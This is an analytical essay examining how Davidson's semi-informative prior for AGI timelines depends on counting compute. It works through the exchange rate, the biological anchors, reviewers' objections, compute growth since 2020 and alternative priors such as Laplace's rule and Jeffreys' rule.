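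Davidson's decision to include this line in the letter and leave out others also needs explaining. He excludes even what he calls moderate considerations, such as the judgment that AGI won't arrive before 2023 because current systems are still some way from it. Someone outside the field could learn either fact about AI in a sentence, but the line about compute raises the estimate, while the judgment about 2023 would lower it. He leaves evidence like that judgment for adjusting the prior afterwards, and ruling out AGI through 2025 cuts his overall central estimate for 2036, which combines all three units, from 8.0% to 4.6%. He could have left the belief that compute drives progress for that later stage too.

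The defence works better if the compute result is a conditional probability, the chance of AGI by 2036 supposing that compute is a key driver. Anyone can legitimately calculate that without believing the supposition. But to use the answer, a forecaster must decide how likely the supposition is, and the other entries in the letters don't settle that.

Davidson calls both of his methods for choosing the first-trial probability speculative. He says that some speculation seems inevitable in any forecast based on compute, and advises readers to give less weight to units that involve more speculation. These warnings answer the charge that he hides his assumptions or overstates his confidence, but they don't make the estimate an outside view, because it still depends on a model.

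### Who has made the objection

Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic who won't accept a forecast based on compute trends unless they share the inside view behind it. This is close to the full objection, but Kokotajlo was showing how confusing the terms are, not criticising Davidson's prior. The academics who reviewed Davidson's report raised related problems.

Hájek and Jeremy Strasser reviewed Davidson's report, and Davidson thanks them for pointing out the link with reference classes. His reply to them discusses at greater length the objection that AI research isn't a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. In the report, he answers that a forecaster can start counting later or switch to a model in which AGI requires several achievements, and can in any case treat the resulting probability distribution as basic and ignore the trials. He argues that a different family of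 distributions would change the result by less than a factor of two, because his inputs determine most of it. That may well be true, but the choice of unit is one of those inputs, so the objection about compute remains.

The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers with others. In an ideal one, the abstract and introduction make the assumptions clear, so a reader who trusts the authors to avoid errors can skip the rest. In others, readers have to dig for key assumptions scattered throughout. Hanson wrote this a few months before the report came out, but the published version still fits the second description in its treatment of compute. The executive summary gives the compute results without mentioning the supposition behind them. Davidson introduces the supposition much later, and explains in footnotes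 how it and the exchange rate fit the project's rules.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, though he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He suspected that the longer Davidson thought, the more factors he had come up with, such as years, researcher-years and computing power, and that ten smart people would come up with more. This is close to the objection, since it suggests that the list of units reflects what occurred to the forecaster. But Halpern's main complaint was about using a single probability at all, because it would be the same for a coin known to be fair and one whose bias is completely unknown. He preferred a set of weighted probabilities, with a decision rule that accounts for the lack of confidence. When he was shown the results for all three units and asked about major disagreements,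 he repeated this complaint and didn't object to compute in particular. Davidson replied that he had wanted to start with the simplest version, and agreed that the report was one perspective and had probably missed some considerations.

One forum commenter thought the reviews were strongly negative. Davidson answered that the passages quoted from Hájek, Strasser and Halpern were about excessive precision and the use of a single probability, not about whether the estimate was too high or too low. Another commenter called the prior "useless" instead of semi-informative, apparently because of how it uses trials. Someone asked in reply whether the problem was the trials themselves or their constant chance of success, and pointed out that Davidson drops the assumption of a constant chance in his extensions.

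The best-known attack on forecasting AGI from compute, a 2021 essay by Yudkowsky, had a different target, Cotra's model of the compute needed for transformative AI. Yudkowsky compared the model to forecasting AGI from the energy that people and machines use. Anyone who knows how bodies and computers consume power can see that the two figures are almost unrelated. He thought a better understanding of intelligence would make the comparison between brain computation and AI training look just as arbitrary. His own ideas about how to build AGI led him to reject Cotra's calculation, but he thought people without those ideas should be able to see the general point.

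Karnofsky replied that he valued Cotra's model mainly for putting rough bounds on the date, and that much of the criticism applied to using it to pinpoint one. This defence is reasonable for Cotra's model but helps Davidson's prior less. Davidson says his framework handles upper bounds badly, because its long tail pushes too much probability towards the start when a forecaster is confident that AGI will arrive by a certain point. He therefore recommends a different distribution to anyone who thinks AGI is very likely by the time developers use as much compute as evolution did.

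Yudkowsky's argument bears on the three versions of the compute model that borrow biological estimates, and two of those versions use Cotra's figure for evolution. It doesn't affect the version based on the exchange rate. Someone could also accept the whole argument and still believe that each doubling of compute brings AGI closer.

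## How much of the result depends on the assumptions about compute

Counting calendar years gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, while Davidson's central estimate using compute is 15%. Changing the unit alone accounts for almost none of the difference, even though compute has grown very fast. Nearly half of the rise comes from how he converts research in other fields into compute. The rest comes from estimates based on biology, combined with counting failures from a later date.

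### The compute forecast as a formula

The calendar-year formula, m/(N − 1 + n + m), also works for compute, but there it is easier to measure growth in factors of ten than in rises of 1%. About 231 successive rises of 1% make a factor of ten, and dividing every term by 231 gives

D/(M + n + D)

D is the growth in the compute record from 2020 to 2036, and n is its growth from the start-time to 2020. M is the growth after the start-time that would have given a 50% chance of AGI, as judged before any failures. All three are measured in factors of ten, so hundredfold growth is 2.

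Davidson did his calculations in code and doesn't give the formula in this form. The percentages below, except those attributed to him, come from putting his inputs into the formula, before rounding.

In his main text, the price of compute falls by 11 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. Spending on the largest system rises from $1 to GPT-3's $4.6 million, which adds another 6.7 orders of magnitude, so n is 17.7.

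He expects the price to fall another hundredfold by 2036. His two spending forecasts give a D of 3.3 if the largest training run costs $100 million and 6.3 if it costs $100 billion. One of his table headings gives the larger sum as $100 million too, but the results under it match $100 billion. He calls the $100 million forecast conservative because spending on the largest runs grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. Spending would reach $100 million if it rose about another twentyfold.

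M is harder to find because it expresses a belief about how much compute AGI needs. In the exchange-rate version of the model, Davidson derives it from the calendar-year prior, which reaches even odds at 299 years. He puts research growth in a typical field at 4.3% a year. At that rate, cumulative researcher-years would rise over 299 years by 299 × log₁₀(1.043), or 5.5 factors of ten. He then multiplies this by X, the exchange rate between research and compute. With X = 5, M is 27.3.

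The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 3.3/(27.3 + 17.7 + 3.3), about 7%, in the cheaper case and 6.3/(27.3 + 17.7 + 6.3), about 12%, in the more expensive one. Davidson's average of the two cases is 9.5%, so the formula reproduces his model well.

Some details barely change the result. He notes in a footnote that the price of compute fell by 13.5 factors of ten, not 11. Using that figure would lower the first estimate only from 6.9% to 6.6%. Starting from $100 of compute in 1956 instead of $1 would raise it to 7.2%.

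### The exchange rate

X has a much larger effect. This table shows the results for the three values that Davidson tried, along with the chance that the same prior would have given to AGI arriving by 2020:

| X | M | AGI by 2036, $100 million | AGI by 2036, $100 billion | AGI by 2020, as judged in 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% | 76% |
| 5 | 27.3 | 6.9% | 12.3% | 39% |
| 10 | 54.7 | 4.4% | 8.1% | 24% |

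Moving from X = 10 to X = 1 nearly triples the estimate. The increase would be larger if the failures to build AGI before 2020 didn't lower the estimate. Someone who adopted X = 1 in 1956 and knew how compute would grow should have thought AGI 76% likely by 2020, so its absence would have been quite surprising. In the calendar-year case, the corresponding probability is only 18%.

The failures also limit how high the estimate can go. Even if M were zero, n would still be 17.7, so the chance of AGI by 2036 could not exceed 16% in the cheaper case or 26% in the more expensive one. Davidson's most optimistic combination, X = 1 with a first-trial probability of 1/50 for calendar years, gives 16% and 26%. X matters more when the inputs are sceptical. With a first-trial probability of 1/3,000, counting years gives about 0.5%. Counting compute gives 4.4% or 8.1% if X is 1, but only 1.1% or 2.1%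 if X is 5.

So the evidence for X needs to be good, but it is thin. To get X from the ImageNet study, Davidson had to assume a growth rate for cumulative researcher-years. He used 11% a year, but the rates he found in various sources ranged from 3% to 21%. At 21%, researcher-years would have nearly quadrupled over the study's seven years, and X would be about 2.8. At 7%, X would be 8, and at 3% it would be 18. The lowest rate is hard to believe for a field that was booming, but X could easily be off by a factor of two even if the ImageNet result itself is right.

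That result covers only one task. Davidson warns that it may understate X because researchers also contribute in other ways, such as inventing new architectures. It may also overstate X, because the calculation attributes all of the improvement to researchers, even though the experiments they run to test new algorithms take compute.

Davidson argues that compute can drive AI progress even at X = 5, provided it grows fast enough. That value may seem high because it makes a doubling of compute worth much less than a doubling of research. But by his figures, the compute record doubled about 59 times between 1956 and 2020, which at X = 5 is worth about 12 doublings of research. Research growing at 11% a year would have doubled about 10 times in that period.

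When X is very high, the estimate falls below the 4.2% for calendar years. For example, X = 40 gives 1.4% and 2.6%. This happens because only compute produces trials in this version, so raising X reduces compute's contribution without letting research take its place. A forecaster who thinks that research matters much more than compute therefore can't express this by choosing a large X, and should use a different unit.

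### Changing the unit and nothing else

To isolate the effect of the unit, suppose a forecaster still believes that AGI has an even chance of arriving within 299 years, but now counts compute and treats its pace of growth from 1956 to 2020 as ordinary. The record grew by 17.7 factors of ten in those 64 years, nearly doubling every year. At that pace, it would grow by 82.5 factors of ten in 299 years, so M is 82.5.

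If compute keeps growing at the same pace until 2036, D is 4.4 and the chance of AGI is 4.4/(82.5 + 17.7 + 4.4), or 4.2%. This equals the calendar-year result because every year then contains the same number of trials. Davidson's two spending forecasts give 3.2% and 6.0%. These differ from 4.2% only because compute grows somewhat more slowly than before in one forecast and faster in the other.

The average of those two is 4.6%, compared with 9.6% when M is 27.3. Both calculations use the same unit, past failures and spending forecasts. Only M changes, so the difference comes from the exchange rate and the comparison with research in a typical field. The recalibrated version amounts to setting X at about 15.

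A forecaster can count in compute and still get the same answer as counting in calendar years, so the arithmetic doesn't support a critic's complaint that someone chose a fast-growing unit to get an early date. The estimate rises because the forecaster believes that compute has advanced AI further than an ordinary field would have advanced in the same time, and the forecaster has to put a number on how much further.

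### The case for comparing AI with a typical field

Davidson has a good reason for not calibrating the prior this way. As with researcher-years, the forecast should rise if AI's inputs have grown faster than those of a typical field, but the recalibrated version can't reflect that. If compute had grown ten times as fast since 1956, the estimate would still be 4.2%, provided the growth was steady and continued at the same pace to 2036. Decades of letters about compute would change the isolated forecaster's estimate only by showing whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

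His comparison also works in years. With X = 5, an ordinary year of research in a typical field is equivalent to about 0.09 factors of ten of compute. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 193 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 37 or 69, depending on spending. With even odds at 299 ordinary years, the lower figure gives 37/(299 + 193 + 37), the same 7% as before.

This kind of comparison is fairly natural for researcher-years, since it compares growth in AI researchers with growth in other researchers, but for compute it compares growth in AI's largest training runs with growth in other fields' workforces. Davidson restates X in a footnote as the number of doublings of compute that advance AI as much as one doubling of research advances a typical field. The ImageNet study can't measure this number because it compares research with compute within AI, and a doubling of research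 might advance AI more or less than it advances chemistry.

Other fields also got cheaper computers and better instruments during the twentieth century, and a 25% chance of success within a century already includes whatever those contributed. If some of the growth in AI's compute was equivalent to better equipment elsewhere, that part wasn't unusual and shouldn't raise the forecast. M would then be between 27.3 and 82.5, and the average estimate between 9.6% and 4.6%. It is difficult to choose values within these ranges without data on how much equipment improved in the fields used for comparison.

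The typical growth rate is also open to question. Davidson notes that 4.3% is an average for all American research that gives large fields more weight, and that smaller fields may grow faster. When he uses 8.6% instead, the researcher-year estimate falls from about 8% to 5.1%. The same change would lower the compute estimates to 4.5% and 8.2%.

He also tells readers to give more weight to calendar years if they already expected AI's inputs to grow quickly when they chose a first-trial probability. He tried not to let that expectation influence his own choice of 1/300, but in 2021, after decades of falling computing prices, it must have been hard to tell whether he had succeeded.

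One reason to favour Davidson's lower value of M is that it gives a more plausible even-odds point. A dollar in 1956 bought a little under 10⁶ FLOP, so an M of 82.5 puts the even-odds point at about 10⁸⁸ FLOP. That is 47 orders of magnitude more than Cotra's estimate for all of animal evolution, which did produce intelligence. With M at 27.3, the even-odds point is about 10³³ FLOP, which is high but not absurd. Most people would probably reject the recalibrated prior on seeing this, but they would be relying on their beliefs about brains and evolution, which a strict outside view excludes.

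### Biological anchors and the late start

The other versions of the compute model use such beliefs explicitly. Davidson keeps the 1956 start for the lifetime anchor. With the even-odds point at 10²⁴ FLOP, M is 18.2, about two-thirds of its value in the exchange-rate version.

The evolution anchor, at 10⁴¹ FLOP, is less pessimistic than it sounds, because he combines it with the two-week minimum of 10²¹ FLOP and counts failures only from there. M is 20, and n drops from 17.7 to 2.5 because GPT-3 had used only about 300 times that minimum.

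The fourth version does not use trials. Davidson uses what he calls a log-uniform distribution, spreading 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 factors of ten between the two-week minimum and evolution, and reserving 20% for AGI needing more than evolution did. Each factor of ten begins with a 4% chance. Ruling out the ones developers had covered by 2020 raises the chance for each of the rest to about 4.5%, and multiplying by 3.3 or 6.3 gives the result. Each further factor of ten without AGI raises the chance for the next one, because the remaining range gets shorter, whereas in the trial-based versions it lowers the chance.

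| Version | M | n | $100 million | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, X = 5 | 27.3 | 17.7 | 6.9% | 12.3% |
| Lifetime anchor | 18.2 | 17.7 | 8.5% | 15.0% |
| Evolution anchor, late start | 20.0 | 2.5 | 12.9% | 22.0% |
| Log-uniform, late start (Davidson's figures) | – | – | 15% | 29% |

The first three rows are within about a percentage point of Davidson's own results. The evolution anchor gives a higher chance than the lifetime anchor because of the late start, even though it assumes that AGI needs 10¹⁷ times as much compute. Counting from 1956 while keeping the even-odds point at 10⁴¹ FLOP would make M 35.2 and n 17.7, and the estimates would fall to 5.9% and 10.7%. By this calculation the late start roughly doubles the estimate. Davidson gives a smaller effect, a rise from about 12% to about 17%.

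Starting late is reasonable for anyone who accepts the minimum of 10²¹ FLOP, because the failures of earlier decades would then be very weak evidence about the chances above it. But accepting the minimum means believing that AGI will need at least as much processing power as a human brain, and here that belief affects the forecast more than the choice between a lifetime and evolution.

Davidson doesn't combine the late start with the lifetime anchor. Doing so would give AGI an even chance of arriving between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, which he found implies a 30–50% chance of AGI by 2036. He considers that much confidence unreasonable when the hypotheses are so speculative. He also thinks the two ideas fit together badly, because people who favour the lifetime anchor tend to think that AGI might run on much less compute than the brain uses.

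He was willing to use two estimates separately, but he rejected combining them because the resulting probability, two or three times his central figure, looked too high. This shows how much judgment goes into the biological versions. Checking a model this way is sensible, but it relies on a prior opinion about when AGI is likely to arrive.

### What the 15% is made of

Davidson's 15% is an equally weighted average of these four versions and of the two spending forecasts. Each line of the next table adds one set of assumptions to the line above, averaging the two forecasts wherever compute is the unit:

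| Assumptions | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| Calendar years | 4.2% |
| Compute, with its past growth treated as ordinary | 4.6% |
| Compute, compared with research in a typical field at X = 5 | 9.6% |
| All four versions, including biology and the late start | 15% |

The second line adds 0.4 percentage points, the third adds 5.0 and the last adds between 5 and 6. Taking the steps in another order would divide the rise differently, so a small share doesn't show that an assumption is harmless. Still, someone who accepts the compute unit and the exchange rate but rejects the biology should use a figure just under 10%.

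The number of virtual successes also matters more here than for calendar years, because the failures affect the estimate more. When Davidson halves it to 0.5, the lifetime anchor's average falls from about 12% to 9.2%. The 15% compute estimate falls only to 14%, since half of it comes from versions that start late and include few failures. A later table in his report allows for both possibilities and gives 13% as the central compute estimate, though the executive summary still gives 15%.

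Davidson's overall estimate of about 8%, which combines all three units, depends even more on biology. Compute gets 30 of the 100 points of initial weight in that calculation, and 25 of those 30 rest on biological anchors (15 on the evolution anchor and 10 on the lifetime anchor). The other 5 go to the exchange-rate version, whose first-trial probability comes from other technologies. Davidson leaves out the log-uniform version.

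That calculation assumes that the largest training run costs $1 billion by 2036, so D is 4.3. The exchange-rate version then gives 8.8%, the lifetime anchor 10.8% and the evolution anchor 16.2%. Their average, weighted as above, is 13.2%, or 1.5 times the result of the exchange-rate version alone. His low-end estimate gives compute no weight, while his high-end estimate gives it 40 points, 30 of which go to the biological anchors.

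In the executive summary, he says that he gives each unit equal weight and sets the weights by intuition, but the split within compute appears only in an appendix, so readers could easily miss it. The split matters because the defence that the compute figure still draws on the record of other technologies applies to only a sixth of the weight.

### How much of the growth has already happened

All these estimates depend on D, and six years of the forecast period have now passed. Developers often don't publish how much compute they use, so the figures for recent systems are estimates. As of September 2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's records was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to have used more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures that put its training at nearly 10²⁷ calculations.

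GPT-3 set the 2020 record with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra used about 3.5 orders of magnitude more. Davidson's conservative forecast was that the largest training run would grow by 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036, to about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers passed that level ten years early, and Grok 4 had already come close. His aggressive forecast was for growth of 6.3 orders of magnitude, to about 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Measured in orders of magnitude, a little over half of that growth has already happened.

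The record for training compute has grown nearly fourfold a year since 2020, about twice the pace of the previous 64 years when measured in factors of ten. Epoch AI estimates somewhat faster growth for leading language models, about fivefold a year. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as calling GPT-6 Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPU chips, and reports plans to bring 400,000 online. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. To reach the aggressive level by 2036, the training record would only have to nearly double each year, as it did on average between 1956 and 2020.

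In the formula, growth that has already happened moves from D to n. If the record still reaches 6.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2036, total growth and the denominator stay the same, but only 2.8 of the 6.3 factors of ten remain. Each trial-based estimate for the aggressive case therefore falls to 44% of its former value. The exchange-rate version drops from 12.3% to 5.5%, and the evolution anchor from 22.0% to 9.8%. Counting calendar years to the end of 2026 and the recalibrated compute version both give 2.6%.

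A forecaster conservative enough to expect the record to stay at its present level until 2036 would have D = 0. The formula would then give the strange result that there is no chance of AGI by 2036, however many people worked on it and however many smaller systems they trained, because only record-breaking systems count as trials.

At the other extreme, if compute grew fivefold every year for another decade, D would be 7.0 and the exchange-rate version would give 12.6%. But the record would then be close to 10³⁴ FLOP, and at the prices Davidson projected for 2036, a run of that size would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. Growth will have to slow well before that unless computing gets much cheaper than he expected.

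The definition of a trial has also become harder to apply. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, so by that measure GPT-5 wasn't a trial. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used more compute if experiments are also counted, in which case it might have been one. Davidson refers to compute used "to develop" a system, which could mean either measure, and his figure for GPT-3 covers only its training.

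Anthropic's models pose a similar problem. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the company has said its leading models mostly use no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less. A reply points out that the statement covers most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, and that the largest may have used more. Any model that stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP used at most a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, so the formula gives it no chance of having been AGI and doesn't count it as a failure either.

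## The reply that every unit carries assumptions

A defender of the compute unit can accept the objection and reply that it applies to the alternatives too. Counting attempts to build AGI requires deciding which stretches of effort count as equal, and that decision involves some view of how progress happens. If such a view disqualifies compute, the defender argues, it also disqualifies calendar years and researcher-years. The 4.2% for calendar years would then be no more neutral a starting point than the 15% for compute.

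### Years of little effort

Someone who counts calendar years gives every year the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Zabell (1989) follows the debate over Laplace's rule up to Bruno de Finetti, who replaced the unknown chance with a judgment that the order of the outcomes carries no information. For AGI, that means treating 1957 and 2019 as interchangeable. But Davidson cites a count of 22,400 published AI researchers in 2019 and, for one of his growth estimates, assumes there were ten in 1956.

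His calendar unit does account for effort, but crudely. He defines a trial as a year of sustained AI research, so a year without any research doesn't count, and a year that qualifies counts once, however many people took part.

The assumption does little harm when the count starts in 1956, but it becomes absurd with a much earlier start, because a year in which farmers slightly improved their tools then counts as much against AGI as a year of work by thousands of computer scientists. Davidson considers the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since society began, and that AGI would automate all of it, so the count should start in 5000 BC. This adds nearly 7,000 failures and, with a first-trial probability of 1/100, lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 16/(99 + 7,020 + 16), or 0.22%. The first-trial probability then hardly matters, since 1/50 gives 0.23% and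 1/1,000 gives 0.20%.

His remedy is to give early years less weight. He tries three sets of weights, each scaled so that the average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial. These are the results for a first-trial probability of 1/100:

| How each year before 1956 counts | Trials before 1956 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| As one full trial | about 6,960 | 0.22% |
| By world population | 168 | 4.6% |
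| By growth in world economic output | 220 | 4.0% |
| By growth in French income per person | 139 | 5.0% |
| Not at all | 0 | 8.9% |

He chose France because it has good data and was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. He expects this measure to understate ancient progress, because that progress often increased the population instead of making people richer.

Reweighting calendar years raises the estimate about twentyfold, and each way of reweighting them relies on a theory of progress. Weighting by population, for example, assumes that twice as many people make twice as much progress. The defender of compute has a good point, because a forecaster who reweights the years is no longer really counting time.

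Still, the three theories lead to similar answers even though they are quite different. The start-time is not a separate problem either. Davidson explains that starting in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 139 weighted failures is the same as starting in 1956 with one of 1/239. Anyone who takes the ancient failures seriously can start in 1956 with a lower first-trial probability.

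For the modern period, counting years assumes that effort in AI has grown at about the ordinary pace, not that effort is irrelevant. This is because the 1/300 comes from thinking about other ambitious fields, where research was growing too. Davidson's own figures contradict the assumption, since they show growth of 11% a year for AI and 4.3% for research in general.

### The growth model behind researcher-years

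Researcher-years take the faster growth into account, but they need a theory of what research achieves. Davidson uses Charles Jones's growth model, the one he later adapts to compute. In its original form it is

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

where L is the number of researchers and φ again describes how earlier progress affects later progress. If R is the total number of researcher-years so far, the same steps as for compute give

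A = [(1 − φ)δR]^(1/(1−φ))

Equal percentage rises in research therefore produce equal percentage improvements in technology. The exact value of φ changes the size of the improvements but not this pattern.

The pattern requires φ to be below 1. If φ is exactly 1, technology grows exponentially with R, so each additional researcher-year brings the same percentage improvement, however many came before. If φ is above 1, a finite amount of research makes technology infinitely advanced. The twentieth-century record of research supports a value below 1.

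The step from technology to AGI assumes that each 1% improvement has the same chance of producing AGI. Davidson says this assumption is not trivial, since one could instead give equal chances to equal absolute improvements. He supports it with his uncertainty about how much research AGI requires and his impression that impressive breakthroughs don't become more frequent with each successive 1%. This is much weaker support than the record behind φ.

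Percentage increases also need a starting amount. A commenter on Epoch AI's explainer objected that there is no clear-cut first trial, and the objection has some force here, because if nobody had done any AI research before 1956, the first researcher-year would have been an infinite percentage increase. Davidson avoids this by assuming that the field was already growing steadily by then. At 11% growth, researchers would already have done nearly ten times as much work as they did in 1956 itself. The size of this earlier total matters little. Cutting it to a single year's work, and leaving the other inputs alone, lowers the estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to about 7.2%.

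The model also assumes no benefit from spreading research over time, so a hundred people working for one year achieve as much as ten people working for ten years. Davidson notes that he could allow for diminishing returns when many people work at once by raising L to a power below 1. He leaves this out because it would slow AI and other fields equally, and his forecast depends only on how they compare.

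### Equal amounts or equal percentages

The choice between percentages and absolute amounts can affect the forecast far more than the choice between years and compute. Suppose each researcher-year had the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

With one virtual success, the chance that AGI takes more than n trials is β/(β + n), where β is the number of trials that gives even odds. A quarter of the probability lies below β/3 and another quarter above 3β, so a forecaster who counts absolute amounts puts half the probability within a ninefold range of effort. The middle 80% runs from β/9 to 9β, just under two orders of magnitude.

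A forecaster who counts percentage increases in research is far less certain about how much research AGI will take. On Davidson's inputs, the probability of AGI reaches 25% after cumulative research has grown by 1.8 orders of magnitude, 50% after 5.5, and 75% after 16.4.

At 11% growth, cumulative research increases ninefold in only 21 years. Davidson objects that someone deeply uncertain about how hard AGI is shouldn't think it much more likely to arrive in one such period than in the ones before and after it.

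Absolute amounts also make the forecast very sensitive to how one sets the first-trial probability. Davidson sets it so that a field growing at 4.3% a year would get the calendar-year results. With percentages, the two priors agree for every year. With absolute amounts, they can agree for only one period, and the forecaster has to choose which:

- If they agree that even odds come after 299 years, the formula gives a 1.2% chance of AGI by 2036. As judged in 1956, half the probability falls between 2066 and 2087, assuming that 11% growth continues.
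- If they agree on the 25% chance of success within a century, the formula gives a 78% chance by 2036. AGI would already have been 80% likely by 2020.

Both figures come from the same calendar-year prior. The percentage version gives 8% in either case.

The absolute version also responds strangely to failure. As failures accumulate, the yearly chance of success settles at about 10% for a field growing at 11%, and stays there as long as the growth continues. Davidson points out that even a million years of failure would leave a forecaster using this version just as optimistic about the next year.

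In Jones's model, counting absolute amounts of research would be correct if φ were exactly 1, but nothing suggests that it is. It would also be correct if φ were 0 and equal absolute improvements in technology had equal chances of producing AGI. Davidson mentions the condition about equal chances but leaves out the need for φ to be 0, without which equal amounts of research produce unequal absolute improvements.

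So there are good reasons to prefer percentages, but they come partly from a judgment about what a sensible forecast looks like. Counting percentages also has odd consequences. If a field grows at the typical 4.3% until 2100 and then stops growing, counting years and counting percentages of research give the same forecast until 2100. But the chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years is about 1 in 4,000 if one counts years, and about 41% in Davidson's calculation for percentages. This is because each further 1% increase in research takes longer than the last once the number of researchers stops growing, so trials become very rare.

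### Ignorance on two scales

Philosophers have long known that someone who spreads belief evenly over one quantity usually spreads it unevenly over another. Bas van Fraassen illustrates this with a factory that makes cubes with edges up to 2 cm long. Someone who knows only this wants to estimate the chance that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less. Treating every length as equally likely gives 1/2. But a cube that size has a face area of at most 1 cm², out of a possible 4 cm², so treating every area as equally likely gives 1/4. Its volume is at most 1 cm³, out of a possible 8 cm³, so treating every volume as equally likely gives 1/8.

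Joseph Bertrand published a similar paradox in 1889. He asked for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint. Each method looks like a fair way to express ignorance.

Laplace's rule has the same weakness, because it spreads belief evenly over the chance of success in each trial. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that this treats probability as special, when one could just as well use the odds or their logarithm. This choice makes a large difference for a project as hard as AGI. Spreading belief evenly over probabilities gives a 1% chance that the yearly probability of success is below 1/100. Giving equal weight to each factor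 of ten between one in a million and certainty raises that chance to about 67%.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that derives a prior from the design of the experiment and gives the same result whether one works with probabilities or odds. For a fixed number of trials, the prior has half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. The first-trial probability is still 1/2, and by Davidson's calculation this prior would have made AGI 82% likely within ten years of Dartmouth. The rule gives a different prior for an experiment that stops at the first success, a better description of the search for AGI. That prior has no virtual successes and gives no usable forecast until the first success.

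The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that a problem's symmetries can determine the prior. Bertrand didn't specify the size or position of the circle, so Jaynes required an answer that doesn't depend on either, and only 1/2 meets this requirement. He and a colleague tossed straws onto a circle on the floor, and the results matched his answer.

The same approach partly solves the cube problem. Someone with no idea of the cubes' scale should reason in the same way in centimetres and in inches, which leads to equal probabilities for equal percentage changes in size. Using edge, area or volume then gives the same answer. But the total probability is infinite unless one assumes a smallest possible cube, and the answer depends on that minimum. With a minimum edge of 1 mm, the chance of an edge of 1 cm or less is 77%. With a minimum of 0.1 mm, it is 87%.

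Counting research in percentages has the same advantage and drawback. The forecast doesn't depend on whether one counts research or some power of it, which is why the exact value of φ didn't matter. But the forecast does require a starting amount.

Years and compute have no such symmetry. An inch is always 2.54 cm, but compute grows at different rates in different years, and how much that growth helps AI is an empirical question. Anyone who insists that the two units should give the same forecast, or forecasts that differ by a particular amount, is making a claim about AI.

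### A version of Laplace's rule for any unit of time

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show that the rule's forecast depends on how time is divided into trials. They imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a decade and want the chance of another decade without one. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. Dividing time more finely brings the answer down towards 1/2.

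Their solution replaces separate trials with an unknown rate, λ, at which events happen. They look for a prior f(λ) that stays the same whether one measures time in days or years. If changing the unit of time multiplies rates by c, the prior must satisfy

c × f(cλ) = f(λ)

for every c, so f(λ) must be proportional to 1/λ. After S events in a period T, the chance of no events in a further period t is then (1 + t/T)^(−S).

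This formula fails when nothing has happened yet. With S = 0 it gives a probability of 1, meaning that the event will never happen. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success, which gives

1/(1 + t/T)

They get the same result by applying Laplace's original rule to ever shorter trials.

For AGI, with 64 years of failure and 16 years to go, the chance of continued failure is 1/(1 + 16/64), or 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. This almost exactly matches Laplace's original rule. Davidson's formula gives the same result without the initial 299 years that represent doubt about the project. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule performs poorly when a forecaster expects a long wait and hasn't observed for long, and they refer readers in that position to semi-informative priors.

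Their rule makes it irrelevant whether one counts years or months, but a forecaster could apply the same formula to other quantities. With 11% growth in research and Davidson's conservative forecast for compute, the chances of AGI by 2036 are as follows:

| Quantity | Counted in equal amounts | Counted in equal percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 20% | – |
| Cumulative researcher-years | 81% | 20% |
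| Compute in the largest system | 99.95% | 16% |

Changing the size of the unit, for example from FLOP to trillions of FLOP, leaves every figure the same. The differences all come from the choice of quantity and the choice between amounts and percentages, and the rule gives no guidance on either choice.

Davidson says his project made him distrust priors that appeal to simplicity or symmetry. He recommends basing a prior on a broad class of past cases wherever possible. This works well for the first-trial probability, and the result no longer depends on whether a trial is a year or a month. To apply the result to researcher-years or compute, though, he needs to know how much progress each of them brings.

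### How the units compare

The defender is right that every unit involves assumptions, and a critic who rejects compute merely for having some must reject the whole framework. But the critic can argue more modestly that counting compute requires more assumptions than other units do, or assumptions specific to AI. The strength of this argument depends on how many assumptions each unit needs, how well evidence from other technologies supports them, and how much the forecast changes when they vary.

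Counting assumptions is usually unreliable, because anyone can split one assumption into three. The comparison is easier here because three of Davidson's priors build on one another. He gets the researcher-year prior from the calendar-year prior by adding Jones's model and a typical growth rate. He then gets the exchange-rate version of the compute prior from the researcher-year prior by adding X and the rule that only record-breaking systems count. That version therefore keeps the judgments behind the other two priors and adds its own. The biological versions of the compute prior don't build on the other priors this way.

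An extra assumption may be worth accepting if it lets a forecaster use good information. For example, the isolated forecaster's letters would show that AI research has grown unusually fast, and someone who keeps using years as the unit has to ignore this.

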